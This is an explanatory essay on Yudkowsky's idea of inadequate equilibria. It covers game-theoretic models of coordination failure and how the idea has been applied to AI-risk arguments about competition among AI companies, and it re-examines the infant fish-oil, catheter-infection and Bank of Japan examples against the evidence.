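# Inadequate equilibria: why societies fail to act on known problems, and what that implies for AI risk

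## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An inadequate equilibrium is a stable state that is worse than a known alternative and that no single person or organisation can change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, named the idea in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In it he asks when an outsider can reasonably hope to do better than established experts, and he draws most of his examples from medicine, academic research and central banking. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI have since extended the book's argument. They reason that because hospitals and central banks left known problems unsolved for years, governments and AI companies will probably do the same with a danger that is harder to see and much harder to undo.

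The general claim behind this reasoning, called civilizational inadequacy, is that a society's institutions predictably miss available solutions to important problems. Whether it supports a forecast about AI depends partly on history and partly on a few ideas from game theory and economics. Each idea is simple, but they are easy to confuse with one another.

### Stable, bad and unprofitable to fix

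Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a state in which no one gains by changing their own action while everyone else's stays the same. Such a state can be bad for everyone in it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a country with a rule that all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must join in killing anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the rule but obeys it because each expects the others to enforce it, so the country is in a Nash equilibrium.

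Abolishing the shocks would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When nobody makes such a change, the reason is often a lack of common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) of Yudkowsky's book gives Facebook as an example. All of a person's friends may want to leave the site, and each may suspect that the others do too, but nobody leaves because nobody can count on the others leaving at the same time. An assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough others sign, might help them leave together, but Alexander added that such contracts are hard to organise.

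Yudkowsky's own contribution was to distinguish three complaints that people tend to lump together when they call a system broken. The first is that it is inefficient. A price is efficient relative to an observer if that observer cannot predict which way it will move on average. House prices are often inefficient in this sense. Suppose 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only rise are competing for 10,000 houses, while better-informed investors foresee a fall. The investors can refuse to buy, but they cannot borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later for less, as they could with an overpriced share. The optimists therefore set the price, which later falls as the investors predicted.

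A market like that is also inexploitable, meaning that outsiders can see the error but cannot profit from correcting it, so the error lasts. The errors are mostly prices that are too high, since any of the investors could buy a house that was too cheap. Yudkowsky's point for everyday reasoning is that people who correctly see that others are wrong usually can't get rich from seeing it.

Inadequacy concerns results that people want but do not get, whether or not money is involved. Yudkowsky defines it in terms of a rate of conversion between two units, such as years of healthy life per dollar of research funding. A system is inadequate at a given rate if the people in it could reach that rate and many of them want to, but some feature of the system stops them. This definition is narrower than the slogan that grew out of it. Strictly speaking, anyone who calls a whole civilisation inadequate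 has to name what it fails to convert into what, and at what rate it should.

His model of academic research shows how such a blockage persists. A project needs one researcher and one grantmaker. Researchers will take up anything that promises at least two citations per day of work, and grantmakers will fund anything that promises enough prestige per dollar. A project might buy a hundred years of healthy life for each dollar but bring neither citations nor prestige. An altruistic researcher then finds no funder, and an altruistic funder finds no qualified researcher. If grantmakers cared about health, one altruistic researcher could get the project done, but because both groups pursue other things, one altruist is not enough. The competition for citations and prestige also takes up all the labour and money in the model, so a newcomer with a better idea has none to work with.

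### Three causes and where they come from

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of inadequacy into three categories, though he admitted the division was somewhat arbitrary. All three have a longer history in economics.

In some systems, decision-makers gain nothing by deciding well. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, the governors of the Bank of Japan would have earned no bonus if a looser monetary policy had made the country richer. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the many people who would gain from a better policy so often fail to put pressure on decision-makers. Members of a large group share the benefit of a common effort whether or not they contribute, so each has reason to leave the effort to others. A small group whose members each have a great deal at stake organises far more easily.

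In other cases, somebody has the necessary information but cannot get others to believe it. Some doctors knew that a standard intravenous formula was harming infants, but people who didn't understand the chemistry could not distinguish them from anyone else raising a medical alarm. This is a version of the problem George Akerlof described in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), a paper on used cars. If a sound car is worth $10,000, and buyers who cannot tell sound cars from worthless ones think that one in five is worthless, they will pay at most $8,000. Some owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so the share of bad cars on offer rises and buyers offer even less, which drives out more sound cars. An honest seller cannot stop this by saying that the car is fine, because a dishonest seller would say the same.

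The remaining heading covers systems that are broken in several places at once, so that fixing one part isn't enough to fix them. A new ride-hailing service cannot attract passengers without drivers or drivers without passengers, even if both groups would prefer it to the old one. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote much of the founding work on bargaining and coordination, gave a famous example from ice hockey. In the early 1970s, players mostly went without helmets, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore a helmet alone gave up a slight edge and looked timid. Schelling also showed, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that people who need to match each other's choices often settle on whatever each expects the others to expect. These expectations can keep people in a bad arrangement as firmly as in a good one.

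Alexander collected many such cases in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after a devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. His examples range from fish farmers who pollute their shared lake to arms races and cancer cells, and he found the same pattern in most of them. In a competition for one thing, a competitor finds a way to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else. The others then make the same sacrifice or drop out, and those who remain end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but without what they gave up. Alexander named four things that limit this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need for companies to please customers and politicians to please voters, and deliberate coordination. He feared that new technology would weaken the first three, and much of the later pessimism about AI starts from that fear.

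The weakness of such a flexible toolkit is that it can explain nearly any disappointment after the fact. Yudkowsky addressed this in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), where he argued that each failure leaves only a limited amount to explain, that the possible explanations compete with one another, and that sloppy cynicism will usually be wrong. For instance, if parents let sick babies die because they did not care, then parents should rarely make extraordinary efforts to save their babies, but such efforts are not rare. Applying this rule to AI means asking which cause is behind each alleged failure, because different causes need different remedies.

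### Five firms

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Five firms are developing a powerful technology, and each must choose to be careful or fast. A careful firm gets 10 if all five are careful and 0 otherwise, because one reckless firm undoes the others' caution. In the first version of the game, a fast firm always gets 6. The second version is the same, except that a firm gets 12 if it is the only one to go fast.

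| What the other four firms do | Careful pays | Fast pays, first game | Fast pays, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are careful | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| At least one is fast | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first game is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. If all five firms are careful, a firm that switches to fast drops from 10 to 6, so none switches and the state is a Nash equilibrium. If all five are fast, a firm that switches to careful by itself drops from 6 to 0, so this state is also an equilibrium, although every firm gets 4 points less than if all were careful. A mix of careful and fast firms is not stable, because each careful firm gets 0 and could get 6 by going fast.

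Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much the firms trust one another. Being careful is a firm's better bet only if it puts the chance that all four others will be careful above 60 per cent. If it judges each of them separately and treats their choices as independent, it must be about 88 per cent sure of each one, since 0.88 to the fourth power is about 0.6. With twenty firms, the figure rises to about 97 per cent. Pessimism in such a game can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky's colleague Andrew Critch reminded him that people who think coordination is impossible will not try it, and Yudkowsky passed the warning on in his preface to an online discussion published in November 2021 by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

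A promise can be enough to fix a stag hunt. Suppose the five firms meet and each announces that it will be careful. A firm that believes the other four can expect to earn 10 by keeping its word and 6 by breaking it. It also has no motive to lie, because a firm that goes fast gets 6 whatever the others do. The announcements are therefore believable, and making them in the same room also creates common knowledge.

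The extra 2 points in the second game undo all this. If the other four firms are careful, a firm earns 12 by going fast and 10 by staying careful. If any other firm goes fast, it earns 6 by going fast and 0 by staying careful. Going fast is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for all five to go fast. Together they then earn 30, when they could have earned 50 by staying careful, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to stay careful are now worth very little, because a firm that plans to break its promise still gains by making one. If the others believe it and stay careful, the firm earns 12 instead of 6, so honest and dishonest firms say the same things, as Akerlof's car sellers do.

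The second game needs something that changes the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 points for going fast makes all-careful stable again, but all-fast remains stable too, so the firms are back in a stag hunt and still have to trust each other. If the penalty exceeds 6, being careful is better whatever the other firms do, so trust no longer matters. Repeating the game can also make all-careful stable. If the firms respond to one betrayal by all going fast forever, a firm that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 4 in every later round. Cheating then leaves a firm worse off if it values the next round at more than a third of the present one.

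Ordinary decency may help as well. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil, argues that he was too gloomy because he seemed to assume complete selfishness, and that the outlook changes if people are, say, 95 per cent selfish. The example of the five firms supports this. When one firm goes fast alone, it gains 2 points and the other four lose 40 in total. A firm that gives its rivals' losses one twentieth of the weight of its own is indifferent between going fast and staying careful, and one that gives them slightly more weight prefers to stay careful. But all five firms must care this much, because one that doesn't will go fast and the others will bear the losses.

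Yudkowsky complains mainly about situations like the first game, where a better stable state exists but a society has not reached it. He is not surprised when people fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement. Writers who apply his idea to AI seldom distinguish the two games, though the remedy depends on which one the AI companies are in. Meetings and public pledges could be enough in the first game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to be able to punish those who defect.

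### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky took up the AI case in the MIRI discussion, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Put together with the 2017 book, these writings suggest an argument in four steps:

1. People inside the AI field see that the technology could cause a catastrophe.
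2. Their incentives keep each of them from acting on that knowledge.
3. Institutions in the past failed on problems easier than this one.
4. Therefore institutions will probably fail on AI.

Premise 1 is true of some insiders. In the MIRI discussion, Yudkowsky said that at least some of the leading people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies developing the most capable models, seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He also said that many others would happily build a dangerous system because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and wouldn't kill anyone. This second group does not fit the pattern of an inadequate equilibrium very well, because its members don't believe there is a danger they need to coordinate to avoid. A treaty or a pledge will not restrain them until they change their minds or somebody compels them.

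Yudkowsky illustrated premise 2 with the incentives researchers face. He treated the time left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, as a shared resource that each researcher has a reason to use up. Researchers get little credit for a result kept internal, more for announcing it, and still more for releasing a paper that explains the method, then the code, and finally the finished model. Each step also helps competitors catch up. The researcher gains salary and prestige while everyone loses time, which is Olson's problem again. Yudkowsky thought it futile to ask everyone to act against such incentives, so he made the smaller request that companies let researchers earn promotion for work they never publish.

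Competition between companies adds to the pressure. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. In his view, if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the problem unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. The number of developers in his scenario keeps growing, unlike the five firms in the invented game, and the calculation above shows how quickly the trust each firm must place in every other rises as firms are added.

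The first two premises are in tension. The 12 points that tempt the lone fast firm represent profit, but a firm that expected its product to kill everyone, itself included, would not count them as profit. If a disaster replaces those 12 points, all-careful becomes stable again. So the more completely insiders accept the danger, the weaker their incentive to race. A race can still start if a firm does not believe in the danger, or if it does but is convinced that somebody else will go ahead regardless, so that its own restraint would save no one. Yudkowsky described both cases in the MIRI discussion. The second is a stag hunt problem of mistrust, which a credible agreement could solve. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which suggests they do not think institutions are certain to fail.

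Premise 3 makes two claims, that institutions failed and that their problems were easier. *AGI Ruin* supports the second with what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again. He argues that if a system is intelligent enough to kill everyone and has the wrong goals, the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. If he is right, repeating the five-firm game doesn't help, because a betrayal that ends the game leaves no later rounds in which to punish it.

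The claim that institutions failed rests on examples, and the 2017 book supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky stated the thesis of civilizational inadequacy as a claim about surprise. He wrote that, given the overall competence of human civilization, nobody should be surprised to find a central bank's professional economists making a mistake that well-known critics have explained in print, even with trillions of dollars at stake. It would be no surprise to find them competent either. This is a sensible reply to someone who insists that the experts must have their reasons, but it does not predict that the experts will fail. Showing that failure is probable requires knowing how often institutions fail at problems of this kind, which a few striking cases cannot show.

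The objection from selected examples applies to premise 3. Yudkowsky himself called his opening examples cherry-picked, which did no harm when they only illustrated a way of thinking, but the argument about AI relies on them much more heavily, as evidence. The writer Matthew Barnett has also disputed the facts of one of the book's two main anecdotes, the one about Japan, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. The premise rests on so few cases that losing one would weaken it.

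Yudkowsky's own pessimism does not rest chiefly on this argument. When a participant in the MIRI discussion asked whether technical or social difficulties made him pessimistic, he said technical ones. Even a handful of well-coordinated projects, he said, would not know how to build a system that was both safe and powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unsafe one. The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination failure on the largest scale, since humanity could decline to build such a system. Yudkowsky said he had not seriously considered that possibility, and that given any plausible amount of coordination, the problem was technical. The participant had a point, because safety research has to win a race against time only if nobody can extend the time. The technical argument therefore already depends on a judgement about institutions, which is easier to overlook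 there.

A different objection, aimed at premise 2, is that the argument neglects learning by treating incentives as fixed. Accidents, lawsuits, elections and treaties all change what a decision-maker stands to gain by acting, and some of Yudkowsky's own cases had begun to improve before he published them. For AI, his answer is again the first critical try. Hospitals could learn because their mistakes left survivors and records, but any learning about AI would have to come from smaller accidents before that try. In *AGI Ruin* he doubts that weaker systems will show the faults that matter most in stronger ones. That doubt is about what engineers could learn, and an accident that taught them very little could still frighten a legislature into changing the rules they work under.

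## Two hospital failures: infant nutrition and catheter infections

Yudkowsky's central example in *Inadequate Equilibria* is the American medical system, particularly its treatment of infants who cannot digest food. Many of them have short bowel syndrome, meaning they have too little working intestine to live on what they eat. Doctors keep them alive with parenteral nutrition, a fluid of sugar, amino acids, vitamins and fat dripped into a vein. For decades the fat in the American fluid came from soybean oil, and many infants who depended on it for months developed liver disease. Omegaven, a fish-oil product already used in Europe, seemed to reverse the disease, but it did not go on general sale in the United States until 2018. Yudkowsky says that some people knew how to save these babies, but one institution after another failed to act.

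### How the feeding fluid harms the liver

The liver makes bile and releases it into the gut. In an infant who takes no food by mouth, the flow can slow or stop, which is called cholestasis. Bilirubin, a waste product that normally leaves the body in bile, then builds up in the blood, and over time the liver can scar and fail. The risk rises the longer an infant is fed intravenously. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* (Guthrie and Burrin, 2021) cites a study of 6,543 infants given intravenous nutrition containing soybean oil. Cholestasis developed in 14 per cent of those fed this way for two to four weeks and in 85 per cent of those fed this way for more than 100 days.

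Yudkowsky blamed the mix of fats. About half of the fat in soybean oil is linoleic acid, an omega-6 fat, and only 9 per cent is the omega-3 fat from which the body can make DHA, a building block of the brain and other tissues. The body makes DHA slowly, and omega-6 fats compete for the same chemical pathway, so an infant fed on soybean oil may not get enough DHA. Fish oil supplies it directly.

The chemistry is sound, but it may not explain the liver disease. Soybean oil also contains phytosterols, cholesterol-like plant compounds that the gut normally keeps out of the blood. When infused into a vein, they collect in the liver, and in cell experiments one of them blocked a receptor that activates the pumps that remove bile acids. Soybean emulsions are also low in usable vitamin E. Omegaven has plenty of vitamin E and almost no phytosterols, so any of these differences could matter, and Guthrie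 and Burrin find no consensus on which does. The manufacturer concedes on the US label, reproduced in RegDataLab's *Fish oil*, that the results have not been shown to come from the ratio of omega-6 to omega-3 fats. Yudkowsky's informed outsiders, who were supposed to work out the answer from the metabolic pathway, may therefore have been right about the product for the wrong reason.

### The evidence for fish oil

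Yudkowsky took his numbers from a popular diet book, which reported that 4 of 42 infants on fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 on soybean oil. The figures are correct and come from *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009), a study led by the surgeon Mark Puder at Boston Children's Hospital. Three infants died in the fish-oil group and twelve in the soybean-oil group. Among survivors who had not needed a transplant, cholestasis cleared during intravenous feeding in 19 of 38 infants on fish oil and 2 of 36 on soybean oil.

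These are large differences, but Puder's team did not assign infants to the two oils at random. They gave fish oil to all 42 infants in their trial, with the doctors' knowledge, and compared them with 49 others who had received only soybean oil. The team described the comparison group as contemporary, which is better than a historical group because medical care can improve considerably over time. Some of the sickest infants may still have died before anyone could get fish oil for them, which would make fish oil look more effective than it was.

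A more serious difficulty is that, in most of the early studies, infants on soybean oil received 3 grams of fat per kilogram of body weight a day, while infants on fish oil received 1 gram. A lower dose of soybean oil is also easier on the liver. In one early comparison that Guthrie and Burrin describe, cholestasis developed in 10 of 18 patients on 3 grams of soybean oil but in only 1 of 17 on 1 gram. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effect of Combination of Pure Fish Oil* (2019) also gives the lower dose as a possible reason for the good American results.

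Two randomised trials compared fish oil with soybean oil at the same dose. In Hong Kong, infants who already had cholestasis received 1.5 grams a day. Fish oil stopped the disease from getting worse but did not clear it, and bilirubin fell faster in the fish-oil group once the infants moved on to ordinary feeding. The other trial tested whether fish oil could prevent cholestasis, using 1 gram a day from the start. No infant in either group developed it, so the trial could not show whether one oil prevented it better than the other. A third randomised trial tested a mixture of soybean, coconut, olive and fish oils in infants who already had cholestasis. Over eight weeks, bilirubin fell from 35 to 22 micromoles per litre in infants given the mixture and rose from 36 to 69 in those who stayed on soybean oil.

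Replacing soybean oil therefore probably helps infants who are already ill, though by less than the Boston figures suggest, and how much less is unknown. If dose accounts for most of the gain, any hospital could have achieved most of it without asking a regulator, by cutting the dose of soybean oil. But infants given too little soybean oil can run short of fats that the body cannot make.

Retellings also exaggerated the story. In his *Book Review*, Alexander wrote that about a third of the babies who get the soybean formula die, and that the right formula eliminates these deaths. The high death rates were among infants with short bowel syndrome, not all infants on the soybean formula, and three of the 42 infants given fish oil also died. In *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* (2021), Alexander corrected other errors but described what appears to be Puder's study as a randomised trial.

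### Why nobody fixed it sooner

Alexander's correction relies on an award speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to bring Omegaven to American patients. She is an interested party, since her CV, which the FDA has published, lists patents that she and Puder obtained for their hospital on the treatment. But she took part in the events, and her account often differs from Yudkowsky's.

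He began with researchers, who in his view get credit for discoveries but very little for the large, dull studies that confirm them. Gura had trouble well before her work reached that stage. In 2002 she imported Omegaven for a patient with a soy allergy, then persuaded Puder to try the leftovers on mice, and the mice did not get liver disease. She and her colleagues wrote almost 20 grant proposals based on this and similar results, and outside funders rejected them all. "Everyone knows it's not the lipids," people told her. The sceptics had a reason that didn't depend on perverse incentives, because doctors had seen cholestasis in infants whose fluid contained no fat emulsion.

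Journals were slow as well. They repeatedly rejected Gura's discovery, presumably because she could offer only a few case reports. This again differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's account, in which he complained that journals prize discoveries over replications.

Efforts to gather more evidence then stalled, in a way Yudkowsky did not mention. The Boston doctors came to believe in fish oil so firmly that they thought it unethical to put infants in a control group, but without one they could not convince many people elsewhere. Alexander wrote that parents in Hong Kong worked out what was going on halfway through the trial and demanded the fish oil. This part of the story looks most like a real equilibrium, because each side had a sensible reason for its position and, as a result, nobody ran a large trial.

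Hospitals had more freedom to give infants the better formula, Omegaven, than Yudkowsky's book suggests. He wrote that a doctor who gave a baby an unapproved formula would lose their job and, following his source, that only Boston Children's could provide the right one in 2012. But Texas Children's (2018) reported that it too had been giving Omegaven to newborns for more than a decade, under compassionate-use rules that allow unapproved drugs for desperate patients. Other hospitals could also apply. The FDA asked for a cover letter, two forms, a treatment protocol and a consent document, and let hospitals cover several patients with one application. This process was still a burden, and it favoured infants whose doctors had heard of the drug and had time for the paperwork.

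Yudkowsky was harshest on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Gura was much kinder to the agency. The FDA cleared her first import within 48 hours, allowed Boston to keep treating infants and later helped pay for a study. It could not approve Omegaven without an application, and the manufacturer, Fresenius, did not submit one until 2012. The disease was rare and the drug was cheap, so approval was likely to cost more than it would earn. Of all the parties, Fresenius best fits Yudkowsky's category of decision-makers who gain little from deciding well.

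The journalist Kevin Drum argued from the same speech that the case was no indictment of the FDA. Alexander replied in *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story* with a thought experiment about a board that must approve every news article before publication. A reporter finds lead in a city's water, spends years looking for a sponsor for the studies the board requires, and publishes ten years late. She thanks the officials, who were all helpful, but children drank the water in the meantime. Alexander was criticising the strictness of the FDA's requirements, not its staff, and he is right that helpful staff do not make a rule harmless. But the same requirements also stop treatments that enthusiasts wrongly believe in, and for most of this period the enthusiasts for Omegaven had no randomised trial to point to. The delay of one good drug therefore cannot show how strict the requirements should be.

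Yudkowsky underestimated parents, the last link in the chain, when he judged the problem too technical and too short of villains to compete for public anger. Gura's team ran what she called a "media war" to get Fresenius to act. In August 2013, *Fast Track Approval Of The Drug Omagaven*, a petition by someone known only as J.A. (2013), asked the White House to speed up approval and blamed the FDA for insisting on a control group. Two months later, the FDA and a society of nutrition specialists held a public workshop on how to design such trials. Teitelbaum, Guenter and colleagues (2014) published the proceedings as *Proceedings From FDA/A.S.P.E.N. Public Workshop*.

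### Approval, and treatment since

The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, and Fresenius Kabi (2018) announced that it was on sale that December. The approval covers Omegaven only as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already have cholestasis, and leaves open whether it saves lives. In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), FDA staff explained that they had reviewed two single-hospital studies that used past soybean-oil patients for comparison. Neither study could show that fish oil was better than soybean oil, or even that it was no worse, so the staff used the data to check that the children grew normally.

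Doctors now often start with a mixed emulsion such as Smoflipid, which is 30 per cent soybean oil and 15 per cent fish oil. The FDA approved it for children in 2022. Pure fish oil is used as a rescue treatment. In *Fish Oil Monotherapy for Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease on SMOFlipid* (2020), doctors switched 15 newborns who had developed liver disease on the mixture to pure fish oil, and 11 recovered, though there was no comparison group. The disease still occurs, and *Harnessing algae oil as a sustainable DHA source for parenteral nutrition* (2025) gives rates from 25 to 100 per cent, depending on the patient and the method of feeding. The United States was not unusually slow compared with Canada, where CHEO's *Neonatal Drug Therapy Manual* (2024), from a children's hospital in Ottawa, still lists Omegaven under the special access programme for unlicensed drugs.

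### The catheter checklist

Before he used the infant nutrition case, Yudkowsky's usual example was infection from central lines, the tubes that carry fluid or drugs into a large vein near the heart. He said these infections killed 60,000 people a year in the United States and that a five-item checklist would cut infections by half or more. Infants on long-term intravenous feeding also have central lines, and infection through the line is one suspected cause of their liver disease.

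Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, tested such a checklist with colleagues in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, and published the results in 2006. The checklist had five steps: wash hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin and take out any line the patient no longer needed. National guidelines already recommended these steps, and the programme got staff to follow them. Units kept the supplies together on a cart, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and staff regularly saw their own infection rates. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

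The study had no control group, so it could not show how far rates would have fallen anyway. Julian Bion and colleagues examined this in England through Matching Michigan, a programme that about 200 intensive care units joined in stages. In their 2013 report, the rate in adult units fell 60 per cent over 20 months, from 3.7 to 1.48. But the decline did not speed up after units received the training, and units still waiting for it improved too. English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections, and the programme may have added little. Jill Marsteller and colleagues (2012) found a clearer effect in an American trial that randomly assigned which of 45 intensive care units would start first. Rates fell from 4.5 to 1.3 in the units that started first and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those that waited.

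The English result casts doubt on the training programme, but not on precautions such as clean hands and sterile drapes. It also makes the case weaker evidence for pessimism, because it suggests that hospitals were improving in several ways at once. Yudkowsky acknowledged a 43 per cent fall in infections across the United States, which he linked to partial adoption of such precautions, and he changed examples because of it. In a footnote he passed on the suggestion that the Affordable Care Act had helped by tying federal payments to infection rates. In 2008, before the Act passed, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, had already stopped paying hospitals extra for treating these infections, so hospitals lost money on the results of their own mistakes, which they had once been able to bill for.

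### What the delays cost

Neither failure was permanent. A handful of people in Boston, with some help from the regulator and a good deal of publicity, eventually changed a system that was supposed to be impossible to change. This supports the weaker claim that medicine acts late on what it knows, rather than the claim that it doesn't act, though for patients acting late can be as bad as never acting.

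The length of the delay depends on when the answer counts as known. An infant with liver disease first received Omegaven in 2004, fourteen years before its approval. The delay is nine years if counted from Puder's 2009 paper and six if counted from the company's application. Alexander first wrote of twenty years of preventable deaths and later revised the figure to between five and ten.

Yudkowsky cited estimates that about 1,000 American infants a year are born with short bowel syndrome and that two-thirds of them develop the liver disease. In Puder's study, 24 per cent of infants on soybean oil died, compared with 7 per cent of those on fish oil. If fish oil caused the whole difference, and no infant could get it before approval, the delay caused about 115 deaths a year, or a little over 1,000 in the nine years after 2009. This is a rough upper limit, because both assumptions are too strong.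 If the oil caused only half the difference, and half the infants who needed it got it through compassionate use, the nine-year total drops to about 260.

The catheter infections probably killed far more people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that American intensive care units had 43,000 such infections in 2001 and 18,000 in 2009. (Yudkowsky's 60,000 deaths a year therefore looks too high, even allowing for infections elsewhere in hospitals.) If the number fell steadily, those eight years had about 100,000 more infections than they would have had at the 2009 rate. The CDC estimated that 12 to 25 per cent of infected patients die, which gives 12,000 to 25,000 deaths, although many of these patients were gravely ill and would have died anyway. Doctors could legally have taken preventive steps such as washing their hands, without waiting for a drug company to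 apply for anything.

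## The Bank of Japan and the outsider who claims to know better

Yudkowsky opened *Inadequate Equilibria* with the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, whose board he believed had made an enormous mistake that even an amateur could see. The nine-member board can change Japanese monetary policy by majority vote, whereas changing how American hospitals feed sick infants took doctors, journals, a drug company and a regulator.

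In an earlier paper, Yudkowsky had refused to use Japan to estimate how fast an advanced economy can grow, because he thought its monetary policy was "utterly deranged". He said the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, when Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavy regulation. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he answered that he had not worked it out himself but had read economists' blogs, chiefly Scott Sumner's, and found the bank's critics more convincing than the bank. He put the cost of the mistake at trillions of dollars.

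Less than a month after this exchange, the bank changed course. Shinzo Abe had recently become prime minister after campaigning for looser money, and a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP, which is output adjusted for inflation, immediately grew by 2.3 per cent after a downward trend. He took this as proof that the economy had been short of money.

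### Why too little money can do harm

Much of the case for looser money rests on the real interest rate, the ordinary interest rate minus the inflation people expect. An interest-free loan has a real rate of minus 2 per cent if people expect prices to rise by 2 per cent a year, and plus 1 per cent if they expect prices to fall by 1 per cent. A central bank cannot push its own rate far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. So once people expect prices to fall, the central bank may be unable to make borrowing cheap enough to revive spending. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, Kuroda's successor, Kazuo Ueda (2024), gives this as a reason to aim for 2 per cent inflation.

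Yudkowsky pointed readers to a second mechanism, sticky wages. Employers seldom cut pay, so when prices fall, the same wage costs a firm more in real terms and it hires fewer people. Sticky wages may have mattered less in Japan than elsewhere. Ueda says Japanese firms protected jobs even if they had to cut wages, and a reader commenting under Yudkowsky's chapter points out that unemployment never rose above 5.6 per cent. There was some hidden slack, though, since many women and older people took jobs once the economy improved.

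### A central banker's reasons for caution

Alexander suggested in his *Book Review* why the board might have kept money tight even as the evidence against it grew. Tight money has a reputation for being responsible, so failing with it looks better for a banker than failing after creating a lot of money, which everyone warned against. Alexander scored each outcome for the banker, using numbers he called "totally made-up".

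| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

Suppose the economy has a 40 per cent chance of booming under tight money and a 60 per cent chance under loose money, and otherwise collapses. The country would be better off with loose money, but the banker can expect 4 points from tight money (0.4 × 10) and only 2 from loose money (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). The banker would prefer loose money only if its chance of success were above 70 per cent. In general, if tight money works with probability p, the banker prefers loose money only if it works with a probability above (1 + p)/2. Even if tight money is sure to fail, the banker will stick with it unless loose money has a better than even chance of working.

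These payoffs explain caution only in people who are unsure. If a banker were certain that loose money would work and tight money would fail, switching would earn 10 points and staying would earn none. The bank was also less conventional than the story implies. It had used unconventional measures since 1999, with a few short breaks, according to an article from Chuo University (2026) by one of eight scholars who commented on the bank's review of its past policies.

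Abe's election changed the incentives. A governor whose government had promised looser money could expect blame for keeping it tight. If the banker loses 10 points for failure under either policy, the best choice is the policy more likely to succeed. The bank had resisted pressure from earlier governments, but an election and a new appointment were enough to change its policy.

This fits an objection in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Aaronson accepted the story about Japan but doubted that most failures need such an elaborate explanation. He wrote that in about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the obstacle was one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. In such cases, replacing the official may be enough. But his estimate comes only from personal experience,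 and someone who suffers under a rule may not see what an official would risk by bending it.

### What followed the change of policy

The bank adopted a target of 2 per cent inflation in January 2013, and in April Kuroda promised to reach it in about two years. Prices jumped in April 2014, but that was almost certainly because the government had raised the sales tax. In early 2016 the bank cut its interest rate slightly below zero. Later that year it switched its focus from the quantity of money to long-term interest rates. The Tokyo Foundation calls this switch tantamount to admitting that the bank had to abandon short-term targets. At his last press conference, in April 2023, Kuroda said that his policies had ended deflation but had not achieved the target, according to Asia Pathways' *Bank of Japan's unconventional monetary easing brings global recognition*.

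Inflation finally picked up in 2022. Ueda credits the easing with helping to end deflation in the mid-2010s, but says that firms began raising prices and wages again because of higher import prices after the start of the pandemic and a growing shortage of workers. The bank ended negative rates in March 2024, but that December Ueda said only that the target was within sight. EconoTimes' *BOJ Holds Rate Around 1.25%* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the bank's rate was about 1.25 per cent and it judged underlying inflation generally consistent with the target. *BOJ to Weigh Further Rate Hikes Including in Dec* (2026) reports that the bank is now considering further increases, possibly this month.

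The growth figures are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett showed that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, but Barnett saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The discussion under his post puts real growth from 2013 to 2017 at about 1 per cent a year.

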